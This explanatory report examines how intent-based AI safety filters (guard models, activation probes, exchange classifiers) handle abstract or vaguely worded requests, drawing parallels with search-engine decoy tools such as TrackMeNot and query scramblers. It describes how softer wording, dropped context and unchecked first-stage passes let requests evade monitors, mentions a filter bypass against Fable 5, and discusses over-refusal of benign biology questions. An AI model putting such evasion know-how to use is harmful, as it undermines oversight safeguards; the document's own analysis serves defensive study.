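# Whether abstract or general requests get past AI safety filters that look for harmful intent

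## What intent-based filters do, and what makes a request abstract

An AI safety filter is software that decides whether a chatbot or other product built on a language model should answer a request. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use these filters because a model that can explain a blood test may also be able to help someone plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The same knowledge can often serve legitimate and harmful purposes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Specialists call a request *dual-use* when its answer could serve either kind of purpose.

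The topic of a dual-use request is rarely enough to show whether the request is harmful, so many filters look for signs of a harmful purpose. A classifier or refusal policy that works this way is an *intent-based filter*. It depends on the conversation containing some sign of the user's purpose. People leave out their purpose for many reasons, most of them innocent, and they often ask a broader question than the one they have in mind. Researchers have tested how well AI systems' filters handle such requests. Evidence also comes from the neighbouring field of search privacy, which studies ordinary users who do not want a search engine to know what they are looking for.

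### The layers a request passes

A request to a large commercial model usually meets several filters, and they work from different information.

The innermost filter is the model itself. Developers train it to decline certain requests, and because it reads the whole conversation to reply, its refusals can draw on everything the user has written so far. This helps because a user's purpose often emerges slowly. The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its GPT-6 Astra model, include conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent typically isn't clear from any single message but can be clear from the conversation as a whole. OpenAI also tested the model on biology prompts, where its replies had a safety score of 0.998 on severe requests and 0.970 on dual-use requests, whose purpose is open to doubt. The shortfall from a perfect score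 was fifteen times as large on the dual-use requests.

This kind of training does not stop every determined user. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for studying separate monitors at Google DeepMind.

One such monitor is the *guard model*, a second language model trained to label requests or answers as safe or unsafe. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, distinguishes two positions for it. At the input, the guard labels the user's prompt safe, controversial or unsafe, sometimes with a category such as violent crime. At the output, it checks what the protected model has written. In either position, it has only the text that the operator passes to it. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) points out that most safety classifiers go straight from prompt to label.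 They don't state what the user was trying to do, so when a label is wrong, it is hard to tell whether the classifier misread the aim or identified it correctly but misjudged the harm.

An *activation probe* reads no text at all. As a language model processes a prompt, it turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, its activations. The probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. In the simplest version that Kramár and colleagues describe, the calculation is

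score = σ( (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ + b )

where xⱼ is the list of activations for token j, n is the number of tokens, and w and b are values that the probe learned from prompts with known labels. The function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and the probe flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. Because the protected model computes the activations anyway, the extra cost is tiny. The best probe that Kramár and colleagues built performed about as well as a classifier running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google now uses probes of this kind in Gemini.

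In principle, a probe could detect a purpose that a request never states, provided the protected model had inferred it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. This argument concerns deliberate manipulation and doesn't show that a probe will catch a request the model interprets as harmless, because the activations may then contain little for the probe to detect.

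The last layer checks the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's version, called an exchange classifier. It first assesses the prompt alone, then assesses the reply together with the prompt, in batches, as the model generates it. Anthropic's older output filter judged replies without the prompt, so it passed some that looked innocuous by themselves. Human testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older system, and 2 in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier. The second rate is about half the first, although a count of two makes the comparison rough. This layer is attractive for abstract requests because a question that reveals no purpose can still draw an answer with recognisably dangerous content.

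Operators chain these filters together to save money. At Anthropic, a probe screens all traffic, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a stronger combination of probe and classifier. At OpenAI, a fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower "safety reasoner" classifies the answer using a written list of threats and blocks high-risk answers. But the second stage never examines exchanges that the first stage lets through.

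OpenAI's first stage filters by topic, so it works the same way whether or not the user states a purpose. Anthropic went further when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. Questions about lab results or symptoms went to a less capable model along with the dangerous ones. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier to separate benign uses from dual-use and harmful ones, and the number of diverted biology requests fell by about 85% in the company's own tests. A developer can therefore filter requests without judging intent, but the filter will also turn away many people who mean no harm.

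### Three different things called "abstract"

Suppose someone who would rather keep their herpes diagnosis private types, "I was diagnosed with herpes last week. How do I treat an outbreak?" They could make this search more abstract in three ways, which have different consequences.

The person could write, "I was diagnosed with herpes last week. What do people tend to do about an outbreak?" This lowers the *explicitness* of the request, which Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, defines as how directly the wording states its aim, independent of what the person is requesting. The person now implies that they want to treat themselves instead of saying so, but a good answer to the plain version is still a good answer to this one.

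The person could also keep the aim and drop the first sentence, asking only "How do I treat a herpes outbreak?" This request has less *stated context*, meaning what it reveals about who is asking, for what purpose and about what target. The sender might be a patient, a worried partner or a nursing student. Missing context rarely matters to a filter in medicine, but it can be decisive in computer security. Security professionals break into systems with the owner's permission, and Anthropic, in describing Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, distinguishes their work from crime by who is doing it and under what authorization. Leaving out context can therefore make a filter either less or more likely to block a request. A request that omits its harmful purpose has fewer warning signs, while one from a security tester who forgets to mention the client's permission looks more suspicious. Filters also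 can't simply rely on the context they are given, since anyone can claim to have permission. Anthropic expects to block this kind of security work in Fable 5 until it has better ways of limiting access to people it knows to be legitimate.

The remaining option is to ask, "I was diagnosed with an infectious disease last week. How do I treat it?" This raises the *generality* of the request, meaning the range of needs it would serve. "Infectious disease" covers influenza and tuberculosis as well as herpes, so an honest answer has to start by explaining that treatment depends on the disease. This wording gives the person some privacy, but it changes the request itself, and the answer will leave out most of what they needed to know.

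In everyday use these changes occur together, because a hurried or embarrassed person tends to be vague in every respect. Experiments need to test them separately, because the fact that a filter misses harmful requests with softer wording is not evidence that it would also miss broader questions, or that the answers to those questions would help the person asking.

### Three questions for every case

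Judging whether a filter has failed on an abstract request requires knowing whether the filter flagged the request, whether the model answered it, and whether the answer would help achieve the original aim.

Most evaluations measure only whether a request is flagged. Karne argues that this is the wrong measure, because a flag adds no protection if the model would have refused the request anyway. Karne therefore sampled eight replies to each request and counted it as answered if at least one complied. This is a demanding standard for the defender, and a user who tries only once would succeed less often than it suggests. Karne then graded the answers against the original, plainly worded request instead of the softer wording that produced them, because a critic could otherwise object that the model had only given a mild answer to a mild question.

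The herpes example shows why usefulness needs its own test. A filter that looked for herpes would probably miss the question about infectious disease, and the model would answer it, but the answer would be of little use to the person. Counting this as a successful evasion would exaggerate the filter's weakness. The less explicit version would get an answer as useful as the original question would, so it should count as a successful evasion if it gets past the filter.

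Even a useful answer may add nothing to what the person could find elsewhere. In 2026 researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's filters and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. Many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it is fair to treat a filter failure as less serious when the same answer is available elsewhere.

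People do not always agree on what counts as harmful. Ferrao and colleagues had annotators read 1,275 prompts, chosen because an earlier classifier's results on them were uncertain, then write down what each user wanted and label the prompt safe or harmful. Where two people judged the same prompt, their agreement came to a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The prompts were hard by design, so agreement on ordinary traffic is presumably better. But on borderline requests, two careful readers would sometimes disagree about whether a filter had made a mistake.

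### Recall, false alarms and the rarity of harm

A filter's performance is measured by its *recall*, the share of harmful requests it flags, and its *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless requests it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold for flagging a request increases recall but also produces more false positives. Karne set each filter's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts, which allows a fair comparison between filters.

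When harmful requests are rare, even a filter with a 1% false-positive rate can flag far more harmless requests than harmful ones. In a hypothetical service that receives 1,000,000 requests, 1,000 of them harmful, such a filter flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. The table shows the results at two levels of recall, then repeats the calculation with a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the rate at which Anthropic's newer system refused harmless queries during a month of real traffic.

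| False-positive rate | Recall | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 1% | 30% | 300 | 9,990 | 2.9% |
| 0.05% | 90% | 900 | about 500 | 64% |
| 0.05% | 30% | 300 | about 500 | 38% |

At the 1% rate, an operator would barely notice a fall in recall from 90% to 30%. The total number of flags drops about 6%, from 10,890 to 10,290, while the number of harmful requests that get through rises from 100 to 700. A filter that handles implicit requests poorly could therefore produce about as many flags as before.

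The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold, but by the same arithmetic, each further percentage point of false positives adds 9,990 false alarms, when there are only 1,000 harmful requests to find. Developers weigh this trade-off differently. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their probes, they gave false positives the most weight. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately widened what it calls the safety margin, a band of probably benign requests that the filter blocks anyway, so that only requests that look very clearly safe pass. The result is more *over-refusal*, the refusal or flagging of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

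### What search engines have to do with it

A search engine can record people's queries, and from a series of them it may infer an illness, a pregnancy or a debt they have told nobody about. Some users try to prevent this by running software that sends *cover queries*, decoy searches meant to hide which searches are real from an observer, or by asking about infectious disease when they want to know about herpes. The engine can try to infer what they actually wanted to know.

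An AI provider is in a similar position to a search engine. It receives text from people who may be concealing a purpose, and it has to infer that purpose from the wording, the context and their other requests. Experiments on search privacy are therefore evidence about how much an observer can infer and what people lose by asking in vaguer terms, and researchers can run them without handling dangerous material. The comparison is imperfect. A search engine normally returns results whatever purpose it infers, while an AI provider may refuse. A search engine also points to existing pages, whereas a language model composes a reply to the question, so the loss of quality from vaguer wording may differ between the two.

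The two cases also differ ethically. A search engine that infers an illness someone is hiding threatens their privacy, while an AI provider that infers a hidden plan to hurt others protects the potential victims. But the AI provider also receives questions about herpes from people who have every right to keep their reasons private, and a filter that gets better at inferring purpose may get better at inferring those reasons too.

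## TrackMeNot: how a search engine can pick out real queries among decoys

In 2006 AOL published three months of searches by about 650,000 of its users. It had replaced their names with pseudonyms, but the searches contained enough personal detail for outsiders to identify some of them. TrackMeNot, a browser extension released later that year, sends cover queries to a search engine in the background, so that the engine's record of a person mixes real searches with automatic ones. According to *TrackMeNot* (Toubiana, Subramanian and Nissenbaum, 2011), the goal is that an engine holding the whole record should be unable to tell which searches the person typed.

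TrackMeNot protects users only by making it uncertain which of their searches are real. It does not try to hide who they are. The engine still sees the IP address and any account the user has logged in to, and if users search for their own name, that query is sent like any other. To pick out the real searches, the engine has to infer from the text and the user's other activity which queries had a human purpose. Researchers have measured how well an engine can do this.

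### How TrackMeNot makes its decoys

The first version of TrackMeNot took its decoys from a fixed list of keywords, so anyone who had the list could tell that a search for anything else was real. The developers fixed this within a month, and later versions build a list that keeps changing.

Peddinti and Saxena (2010), in *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, read the source code of one of these later versions before they attacked it. When installed, the program fills its list with phrases from news feeds. At intervals it picks a phrase at random and sometimes alters it, such as by shortening it to its longest word or putting it in quotation marks. It submits the phrase with the same technical details that the user's browser would send, and it may follow a link on the results page, avoiding advertisements. It then replaces an old entry in the list with a new keyword from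 the results. The program also learns from the results of the user's own searches, so over time the decoys move closer to the user's interests. An optional "burst mode" sends several related queries in quick succession, as people often do.

As the decoys drift toward a person's interests, they become harder to filter out, but they also reveal those interests. If someone searches for a herpes treatment and the program sends other medical searches as decoys, the search engine's operator may not know which illness the person has but can guess that they are worried about one.

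Toubiana and colleagues turned this into a choice between two modes. In the "topic-exposed" mode, the decoys stay within the user's own broad topics, and the engine can see those topics. In the "topic-obfuscated" mode, the program adds topics the user doesn't care about, which takes many more decoys. They concede that strong guarantees in the second mode are fundamentally hard to achieve against a powerful observer. They were defending against the "simplistic" analysis they believed search engines used at the time.

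### Sixty users and off-the-shelf classifiers

Testing TrackMeNot on its real users would mean recording everything they search for, which is what those users are trying to prevent. Peddinti and Saxena therefore built artificial users from the AOL records. They chose 60 people, fifteen from each of four groupings: number of searches, time between searches, share of searches on sensitive subjects, and whether they searched on weekdays or at weekends. These people were chosen for variety, so the averages describe the 60 and aren't an estimate for the general public.

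The researchers used each person's searches from March and April 2006 as the history a search engine would already have when that person installed TrackMeNot, and the May searches as the test. Sixty machines each ran Firefox with TrackMeNot and a second extension, which submitted one person's May searches to Google at the logged times, shifted to the present. TrackMeNot reacted as it would to a live user. After a month, the researchers had 60 records of mixed real and decoy queries, and they knew the origin of every query.

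They then played the part of the search engine, using an open-source machine-learning toolkit with its default settings. In the main test, the classifiers' only input was which words each query contained. They trained the classifiers on the person's own searches from March and April and on a log of 42,334 decoys, which a separate copy of TrackMeNot had produced in a week on a desktop computer.

On average, the classifiers identified 48.88% of the real queries and mistook 0.02% of the decoys for real ones. The first figure slightly overstates the engine's ability, because it uses the best result from three classifiers. Results also varied widely between users, with the classifiers finding every real query for some and fewer than 10% for others. They did among their worst on the eight people who searched least, finding an average of 11.5% of their real queries, probably because two months of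 those searches provided little training data.

The best classifier identified almost all the searches of ten people. Five of them searched only at weekends (99.99%) and five searched throughout the week (99.92%). Excluding these ten lowers the average to about 39% for the remaining fifty. The classifiers in the main test never saw the dates, so timing can't explain the weekend group's result. Peddinti and Saxena say it does, because if a person searches only at weekends, every weekday query must be a decoy. Timing also doesn't explain why people who searched all week were just as exposed, or why the figure was only 12.28% for the five who searched only on weekdays, whose weekend decoys should have been equally obvious. With five people in each group, the difference may come from the vocabulary of a few individuals.

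Peddinti and Saxena conclude from the tiny error rate on decoys that a query labelled real is very probably real. Whether this holds depends on how many decoys there are, for the same reason that a 1% false-positive rate is a problem for an AI filter. Their separate copy of TrackMeNot sent about 42,000 decoys in a week, and at an error rate of 0.02%, about eight of those would be labelled real. Most AOL users made fewer than 100 searches in three months, or fewer than eight a week. If the engine found half of those, it would have at most four real searches mixed in with eight decoys. The problem mostly disappears if TrackMeNot sends decoys more slowly, and users can set the rate.

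### What the engine had to know

In a preliminary test on two users, a standard classifier identified real queries mainly by their words. It found 92.59% and 85.19% of the users' real queries from the words alone, and 14.44% and 3.17% from the date and time alone. Adding the date and time to the words did not improve the result for either user, and made it much worse for the second.

But the words helped only when combined with the person's past searches. When Peddinti and Saxena trained the classifiers on one user's searches and tested them on three other users, the classifiers found none of the real queries. The researchers also tried clustering, which sorts queries into groups without labelled examples, but it put each user's real searches and decoys in the same group. So the classifiers had learned what one person's searches and TrackMeNot's tend to look like, rather than how to recognise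 human searches in general.

A search engine can collect examples of both real and decoy queries with almost no effort. Everything a person searched for before installing TrackMeNot is real, and anyone can install the program and record the decoys it sends. These examples are the engine's main advantage, and the user can't take back the real ones because the engine had them before the user decided to hide anything.

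Toubiana and colleagues replied that the attack threw away about half of the real queries along with the decoys. They counted this as a kind of success, because an engine that wants a clean profile of the user has to discard true information, and the more it discards, the better the program has done its job. They also objected that the test ran TrackMeNot only on its default settings and never restarted the browser, which stopped the program from refreshing its list from the news. Peddinti and Saxena had acknowledged that the lack of restarts might matter. Toubiana and colleagues had since added more feeds and made other changes, and they expected the attack to do worse against the new version.

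How much the lost queries matter depends on what the user wants to hide. If the user wants to spoil an advertising profile, losing half the data is a real setback for the engine. But a 49% chance of exposure is poor protection for someone with a single sensitive search to hide. An engine can also install the new version, collect another week of decoys and train again.

### Later attacks

In *OB-PWS*, Balsa, Troncoso and Diaz (2012) looked beyond TrackMeNot, analysed six systems that hide searches among decoys, and found design weaknesses in all of them. Some of their attacks filter out the decoys, as Peddinti and Saxena did. Others undo the decoys' effect on the user's overall profile, so an observer who knows how a program distorts the profile can recover the user's interests without working out which searches were real.

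In *SimAttack* (2016), Petit and colleagues went back to counting queries. They pointed out that the 60 users in the earlier work included many who rarely searched, and that active users should be harder to protect because the engine has more data on them. To test TrackMeNot, they took 100 of the most active people in the AOL records, each with at least 500 searches. They used two thirds of each person's searches as the history and tried to find the remaining third among 14,880 decoys per person, the number TrackMeNot would send in a month at 60 an hour for eight hours a day.

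Their method is simpler than a trained classifier. It compares a new query with each of the person's past queries using Dice's coefficient, which is twice the number of words the two queries share, divided by the total number of words in both. "Herpes cream" and "herpes cream price" share two words and have five in total, so they score 4/5, or 0.8. The program combines the scores for all the past queries into one number, giving the closest matches the most weight. If that number is above a threshold, the program labels the query real.

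This method found 36.8% of the real queries, and 62.4% of the queries it labelled real were real. Petit and colleagues then assumed that the engine also knows which news feeds the user's copy of TrackMeNot draws on, as it would if the user kept the default settings. The engine could then generate its own decoys and check whether each query looks more like those or more like the user's history. The share of real queries it found rose to 45.3%, and the share of queries labelled real that were real rose to 87.1%.

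They also ran the older approach on the same data. Logistic regression, the type of classifier that had done best for Peddinti and Saxena, found slightly more of the real queries than the new method, but only 29.8% of the queries it labelled real were real. So the worry about rare errors adding up over thousands of decoys was justified, at least for that classifier. With a support vector machine, a more modern classifier, 77.8% of the queries labelled real were real.

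Petit and colleagues found the same share of real queries whether TrackMeNot sent one decoy an hour or 60, because each query's resemblance to the person's history doesn't depend on the number of decoys. Peddinti and Saxena had seen something similar and concluded that sending more decoys may not help the user. But more decoys do make the engine's conclusions less reliable. At one decoy an hour, almost every query that Petit and colleagues labelled real was real, while at higher rates they mislabelled more decoys as real.

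The amount of search history made a much bigger difference. When Petit and colleagues gave the attack only 5% of each person's past searches, the share of real queries it found fell from 36.8% to 12.6%, or from 45.3% to 15.3% if the engine knew the feeds.

The same pattern appeared with GooPIR, a program that joins the real query to several decoys with the word OR and sends them together. Its designers assumed an observer who knows nothing about the user, and who would therefore have a 12.5% chance of picking the real query from among seven decoys. Petit and colleagues picked it 50.6% of the time when they had the user's full history, and 19.3% of the time, not far above chance, when they had 5% of it.

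In a separate test with up to 15,000 users, *SimAttack* measures how well a search engine can work out who sent real queries after the sender's identity is removed. Petit and colleagues matched 36.7% of the queries to the right person when there were 100 candidates, and 11.9% when there were 15,000. The second result is more striking because a random guess would be right about once in 15,000 tries.

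This test also shows when a person's search history stops helping the attack. About three quarters of the queries that the attack failed to attribute with 100 candidates contained no word that the person had used before. When someone searches for an illness for the first time, a word-matching attack may have no earlier words to match. Both *SimAttack* and the earlier classifiers rely on matching words, so they cannot connect a search for "cold sore cream" with past searches about herpes, which share no words with it. A language model can easily make such connections, so an engine that used one would probably do better than these results suggest, particularly on the queries that the older methods missed.

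Both experiments may also have made the attacks look better than they were, because the real searches all came from 2006 and the decoys came from news published years later, in 2014 in the case of *SimAttack*. A name in the 2014 news that nobody had heard of in 2006 would identify a decoy at once. Petit and colleagues found that 85.6% of the words in their decoys also appeared in the AOL records, which limits the problem, but the remaining words could still have helped the attacks. A real search engine wouldn't have this clue, since it would be comparing searches and decoys from the same month.

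Results from separate studies are hard to compare when each has its own users, decoys and definition of success. In *OB-WSPES*, Wei, Gu and colleagues (2021) built a common evaluation system that lets researchers compare how different obfuscation methods perform against modern attacks.

### Three things a decoy system has to hide

*Web Privacy* (Houssiau, Liénart and colleagues, 2023) examines mathematically whether a better program could resist these attacks. It considers an idealised program that sends N different queries every time the user searches, one of which is real. The observer sees all N at once, so cannot use timing to pick out the real one. The observer knows how the program works and what the user tends to search for, and has unlimited computing power, but can only watch.

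They assume that the difference in meaning between two queries can be measured as a distance, and define a topic as all queries within a certain distance of a given one. A short distance gives a narrow topic such as herpes, and a longer one gives a broad topic such as infectious disease.

They then define three requirements. Each takes the form of a game that the observer tries to win:

- *Indistinguishability*: the observer sees the block and has to name the real query.
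- *Coverage*: the observer sees the block and has to name a topic that contains the real query.
- *Imprecision*: the observer sees the block, learns the topic of the real query from some other source, and has to name the query.

α_ind, α_cov and α_imp are the best possible observer's chances of winning, so lower values mean more privacy. None can be below 1/N, because the observer can always pick one of the N queries at random.

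A program can meet one of these requirements and fail another. If it hides "Hiking in Sardinia" among copies of the phrase with small spelling mistakes, the observer can't tell which version the user typed, but the topic is obvious. If it surrounds the phrase with queries on unrelated subjects, the topic is hidden until the observer learns that the user is planning a trip to Europe, because only one query in the block fits that plan.

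The first theorem is that

α_ind ≤ α_cov and α_ind ≤ α_imp.

An observer who can pick out the real query can also identify its topic, and knowing the topic in advance doesn't make the query harder to pick out. A program that fails at indistinguishability therefore also fails at the other two kinds of protection. Houssiau and colleagues conclude that neither TrackMeNot nor GooPIR gives meaningful protection of any of the three kinds, because attacks can filter out the decoys.

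The second theorem concerns a program whose decoys are perfect, so that α_ind is exactly 1/N. It also requires that the topic the observer learns is no broader than the topic the program is trying to hide. Under these conditions,

α_cov × α_imp ≥ 1/N.

To sketch the proof, suppose the most crowded topic in the block contains m of the N queries. An observer who always names that topic is right with probability m/N, so α_cov is at least m/N. If the observer learns the real query's topic, at most m queries in the block remain possible. A random choice among them is right with probability at least 1/m, so α_imp is at least 1/m. The product of α_cov and α_imp is therefore at least 1/N. The full proof also accounts for m varying from one block to the next.

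A block of four equally likely queries, one of them the search for a herpes treatment, illustrates the trade-off. The program can add searches on three other topics, such as mortgages, football and pasta. Alternatively, it can make all four queries about sexually transmitted infections, or make two about infections and two about mortgages.

| Arrangement of the four queries | Chance of naming the topic | Chance of naming the query once the topic is known | Product |
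|---|---|---|---|
| Four topics, one query each | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| One topic, four queries | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Two topics, two queries each | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two topics, three queries and one | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |

With four topics, the engine can't tell which one interests the user, but if it later learns that the user has an infection, it can identify the real query. With one topic, the block already reveals the topic, so learning more about it doesn't help the engine. The even split is a compromise between these two cases. The last row shows that a careless arrangement can be worse than the theorem requires. The engine's best guess at the topic is right three times in four, and a user whose real query is the only one on its topic has no protection once the engine learns that topic.

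Larger blocks lower both chances, but slowly. To bring both down to one in ten, a program needs blocks of at least 100 queries, which means sending 99 perfect decoys with every search. Bandwidth and search engines' query rate limits make that difficult.

Houssiau and colleagues also tested how close a program could come to the limit. They replaced language with a million random points in a square, where nearby points stood for queries with similar meanings, and designed a program whose decoys form clusters. With blocks of ten, they measured the success of the best possible attacks over 10,000 simulated searches for each setting. The results were consistent with the theorem but mostly fell well short of the limit. The program came closest when all the decoys were on the user's own topic, which leaves the topic completely exposed. This is one design in a simplified model, so other programs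 may do better. But the model covers only one search at a time, and real people search for related things in succession, which gives an observer more evidence.

Of the two modes that Toubiana and colleagues offered in 2011, the topic-exposed mode gives up coverage to gain imprecision, and the topic-obfuscated mode does the reverse. The theorem shows that, for programs of this type with a fixed number of decoys, no choice of decoys can maximize both.

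### Decoys as protest

Some developers say this kind of analysis holds their programs to the wrong standard. In their early account of TrackMeNot, Howe and Nissenbaum presented it as a way for people who object to the mass collection of searches to act on their objection. They offered it to those "most motivated to seek reform" and acknowledged that it was imperfect. A protest may succeed without fooling a determined opponent if it makes the data a little less valuable or draws attention to the practice.

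Toubiana and colleagues developed a related argument about what they call reasonable doubt. Let p be the probability, in the engine's eyes, that a given person is running a program like TrackMeNot. If the engine estimates that such a person's record contains X decoys and Y real queries, and if it can't tell them apart, then the chance that any one query is a decoy is

p × X / (X + Y).

If half of all users might be running the program and three quarters of the queries in such a record would be decoys, the chance that any given query is a decoy is 37.5%. That leaves a lot of doubt about whether someone typed a particular search. The same chance applies to people who have never installed the program, because the engine can't identify them, so a popular obfuscator would protect everybody. This protection assumes that the engine can't tell decoys from real queries, which the attacks contradict.

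A more recent experiment gives the protest argument some support. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Firc, Klusáček and Malinka (2025) used the Czech search engine Seznam.cz, which shows users the interests it has inferred about them. They created accounts with identical details and had each submit 300 searches about sport, technology and travel over ten days. For every real search, one account also sent three decoys made of random words from dictionaries in four languages. The engine assigned this account clearly different interests from the account without decoys, while the search results changed only a little. Seven decoys per real search distorted the profile more than one decoy did, and starting the decoys after five days still shifted an existing profile.

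These decoys were strings of random words, much cruder than TrackMeNot's, and a search engine could presumably remove them easily if it wanted to. Firc and colleagues assumed that Seznam.cz wasn't trying to. Their result shows that decoys can spoil a profile when the engine treats every recorded query as real, which may be fairly common, since an advertising system can tolerate some noise.

Houssiau and colleagues reject the protest defence because these tools are presented to users as privacy protection. TrackMeNot's developers promise on its website that it makes accurate profiles significantly harder to build, and the makers of another program recommend theirs to people concerned about their privacy. Someone who believes this may type searches they would otherwise have avoided. They cannot withdraw those searches when researchers find a new attack, because the search engine may have kept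 the whole record and can filter it years later. Researchers have already defeated TrackMeNot with attacks based on the meaning, vocabulary and even capital letters of its queries.

The reply seems right for anyone with a specific secret to keep. It is less convincing for a user who understands the limits and only wants to add noise to an advertising database, but TrackMeNot's promise of less accurate profiles includes no warning that the program is unsuitable for people with a secret to keep.

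### The real query is still in the record

TrackMeNot and GooPIR both send the user's query exactly as the user typed it. The search for a herpes treatment is therefore in the record, and the engine only has to pick it out from the decoys. Because the query is in the user's own words, it closely matches the user's past searches.

If a person searches for infectious disease instead of herpes, the search engine has no herpes query to pick out and has to guess at one that nobody sent. Some privacy tools automate this by replacing a query with several more general ones. Houssiau and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that alter the real query, so their two theorems don't limit how well such methods can hide a purpose. The success rates reported by Peddinti and Saxena and by Petit and colleagues don't apply either, since both studies measured how often an attack recognised the original wording.

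Training a classifier to recognise hidden purposes in AI requests is also harder than training one to recognise TrackMeNot's decoys. A search engine's operator knows that some of a TrackMeNot user's queries are real, and can collect labelled examples of real and decoy queries. An AI provider that receives a vague question doesn't know whether it has a harmful purpose, and has no equivalent store of past requests whose purposes are known for certain.

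Knowing the person's history helps in both cases. Classifiers given the user's own history found almost half of the real queries, but the same classifiers found none when given someone else's. A filter that judges a single request has no history, one that reads the whole conversation has a little, and a provider that monitors an account over weeks may have much more. How well a vague request hides its purpose therefore depends partly on what the same person has asked before.

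## Query scrambling: what a searcher loses by asking in more general terms

Arampatzis, Efraimidis and Drosatos designed a query scrambler, a program that sends more general queries instead of the private one. For a search about herpes, it might send "infectious disease" and "health problem". It collects the results on the user's own computer and uses the private query there to pick out the pages the user wanted.

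The designers wanted to give users plausible deniability. With TrackMeNot or an anonymous connection, the private query still reaches the engine. That can harm a company researching an unannounced product even if the search is anonymous, because the query itself reveals the idea. If the query never leaves the computer, the user can credibly deny having had it in mind.

In principle, a scrambler doesn't have to lose any results. A user could search for a few words so common that nearly every page contains one of them, download all the results and search them offline. The engine would learn nothing about the private query, but nobody can download the web for every sensitive question. A practical scrambler has to send a limited number of queries that are closer to the private one. The experiments measure how many of the wanted pages it still finds.

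### Why pages go missing

A search for "infectious disease" can miss pages about herpes, even though herpes is an infectious disease. The engines the designers had in mind mostly matched words, and many pages about herpes don't contain the phrase "infectious disease". Engines also limit how many results they return, and Google's interface for programs returns at most 1,000. A more general query matches more pages, so fewer of the results returned are likely to be about herpes.

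The designers tried this with a search for "acute hepatitis", which gave ten good results on Google. When they searched for "acute liver disease" instead, none of the top ten results was about hepatitis. A medical search engine that took word meanings into account returned four about hepatitis. The designers had trouble finding a second example that worked as well, so they couldn't say how much such engines would help in general.

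One general query therefore isn't enough. To estimate how many a user needs, the designers turned to the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random coupons a person must draw to get one of every kind. Here the coupons are the 50 pages that the private query would have put at the top. Once the user has found i of them, the chance that the next draw is a new one is (50 − i)/50, so finding it takes 50/(50 − i) draws on average. Adding these up for all 50 pages gives

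50/50 + 50/49 + … + 50/1 = 50 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/50) ≈ 225 draws.

The user needs 45 general queries to make 225 draws if each query returns five of the wanted pages, but only 15 queries if each returns 15.

Much of this effort goes into finding the last few pages. The final page takes 50 draws on average, or ten queries at five hits each. After m draws, a user can expect to have found 50 × (1 − (49/50)^m) different pages, which is about 43 of the 50 after 20 queries (100 draws).

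The calculation assumes each query returns pages independently of the others. In the designers' experiments, different general queries tended to return the same wanted pages. Users would therefore have found fewer pages than the formula predicts, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew.

### The 2013 experiment

The first scrambler found its general terms in WordNet, a database of about 150,000 English words and phrases that links many of them to broader terms. To judge how far a substitute was from the original, it used a similarity score for pairs of words:

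similarity = 2 × depth of the nearest shared ancestor / (depth of word 1 + depth of word 2)

Depth is the number of levels from the top of WordNet's hierarchy. For a word ten levels down and a substitute that is the broader term two levels above it, the nearest shared ancestor is the substitute itself, so the score is 2 × 8 / (10 + 8), or 0.89. The program averaged the scores for longer queries. The designers excluded substitutes that scored below 0.7 because these had almost nothing to do with the original.

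For the test, four people went through search logs and picked 95 queries they thought someone might want to keep private. The designers set up their own search engine on 50 million English web pages and recorded the top 50 results for each private query. They then ran the general queries, took up to 1,000 results from each, and counted how many of the original 50 pages these included.

When the designers merged the ranked lists, they recovered two or three of the 50 pages. They did better by indexing all the results on the user's side and running the private query on that small collection, which put at best seven or eight of the 50 pages back in the top 50. The general queries had together found nearly 13, so the final sorting step lost about five. The designers blamed the local collection, because all its pages were on related subjects. Ranking programs give more weight to rare words, and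 word counts from such a collection are a poor measure of which words are rare.

These results are for the mildest setting, which allowed substitutes close to the original. With the most distant substitutes, even a perfect sorting step would have recovered only about 7.5 of the 50 pages. At that setting, WordNet had suitable substitutes for only 58 of the 95 queries.

On average, about five of the 1,000 results for a general query were pages the searcher wanted, the same figure the designers had used in their coupon calculation. Leaving out the queries that found no wanted pages raises the average to 18, which implies that roughly seven in ten queries found none. Two terms can be close in WordNet without appearing on the same web pages.

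### Measuring generality by counting pages

In 2015 the designers replaced WordNet with statistics on which words occur together. The new program gathers these from a sample of a few thousand pages that it collects from the search engine. It then looks for queries that should return many of the wanted pages while meeting a privacy requirement that the user sets.

Two measures express that requirement. Let H_q be the set of pages that match the private query, H_w the set that match the general one, and N the number of pages in the collection. Then

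k = |H_w| / |H_w ∩ H_q|

g = |H_w| / N

The first measure, k, is 1 divided by the general query's precision (the share of its results that also match the private query). The second, g, is the share of the whole collection that the general query matches.

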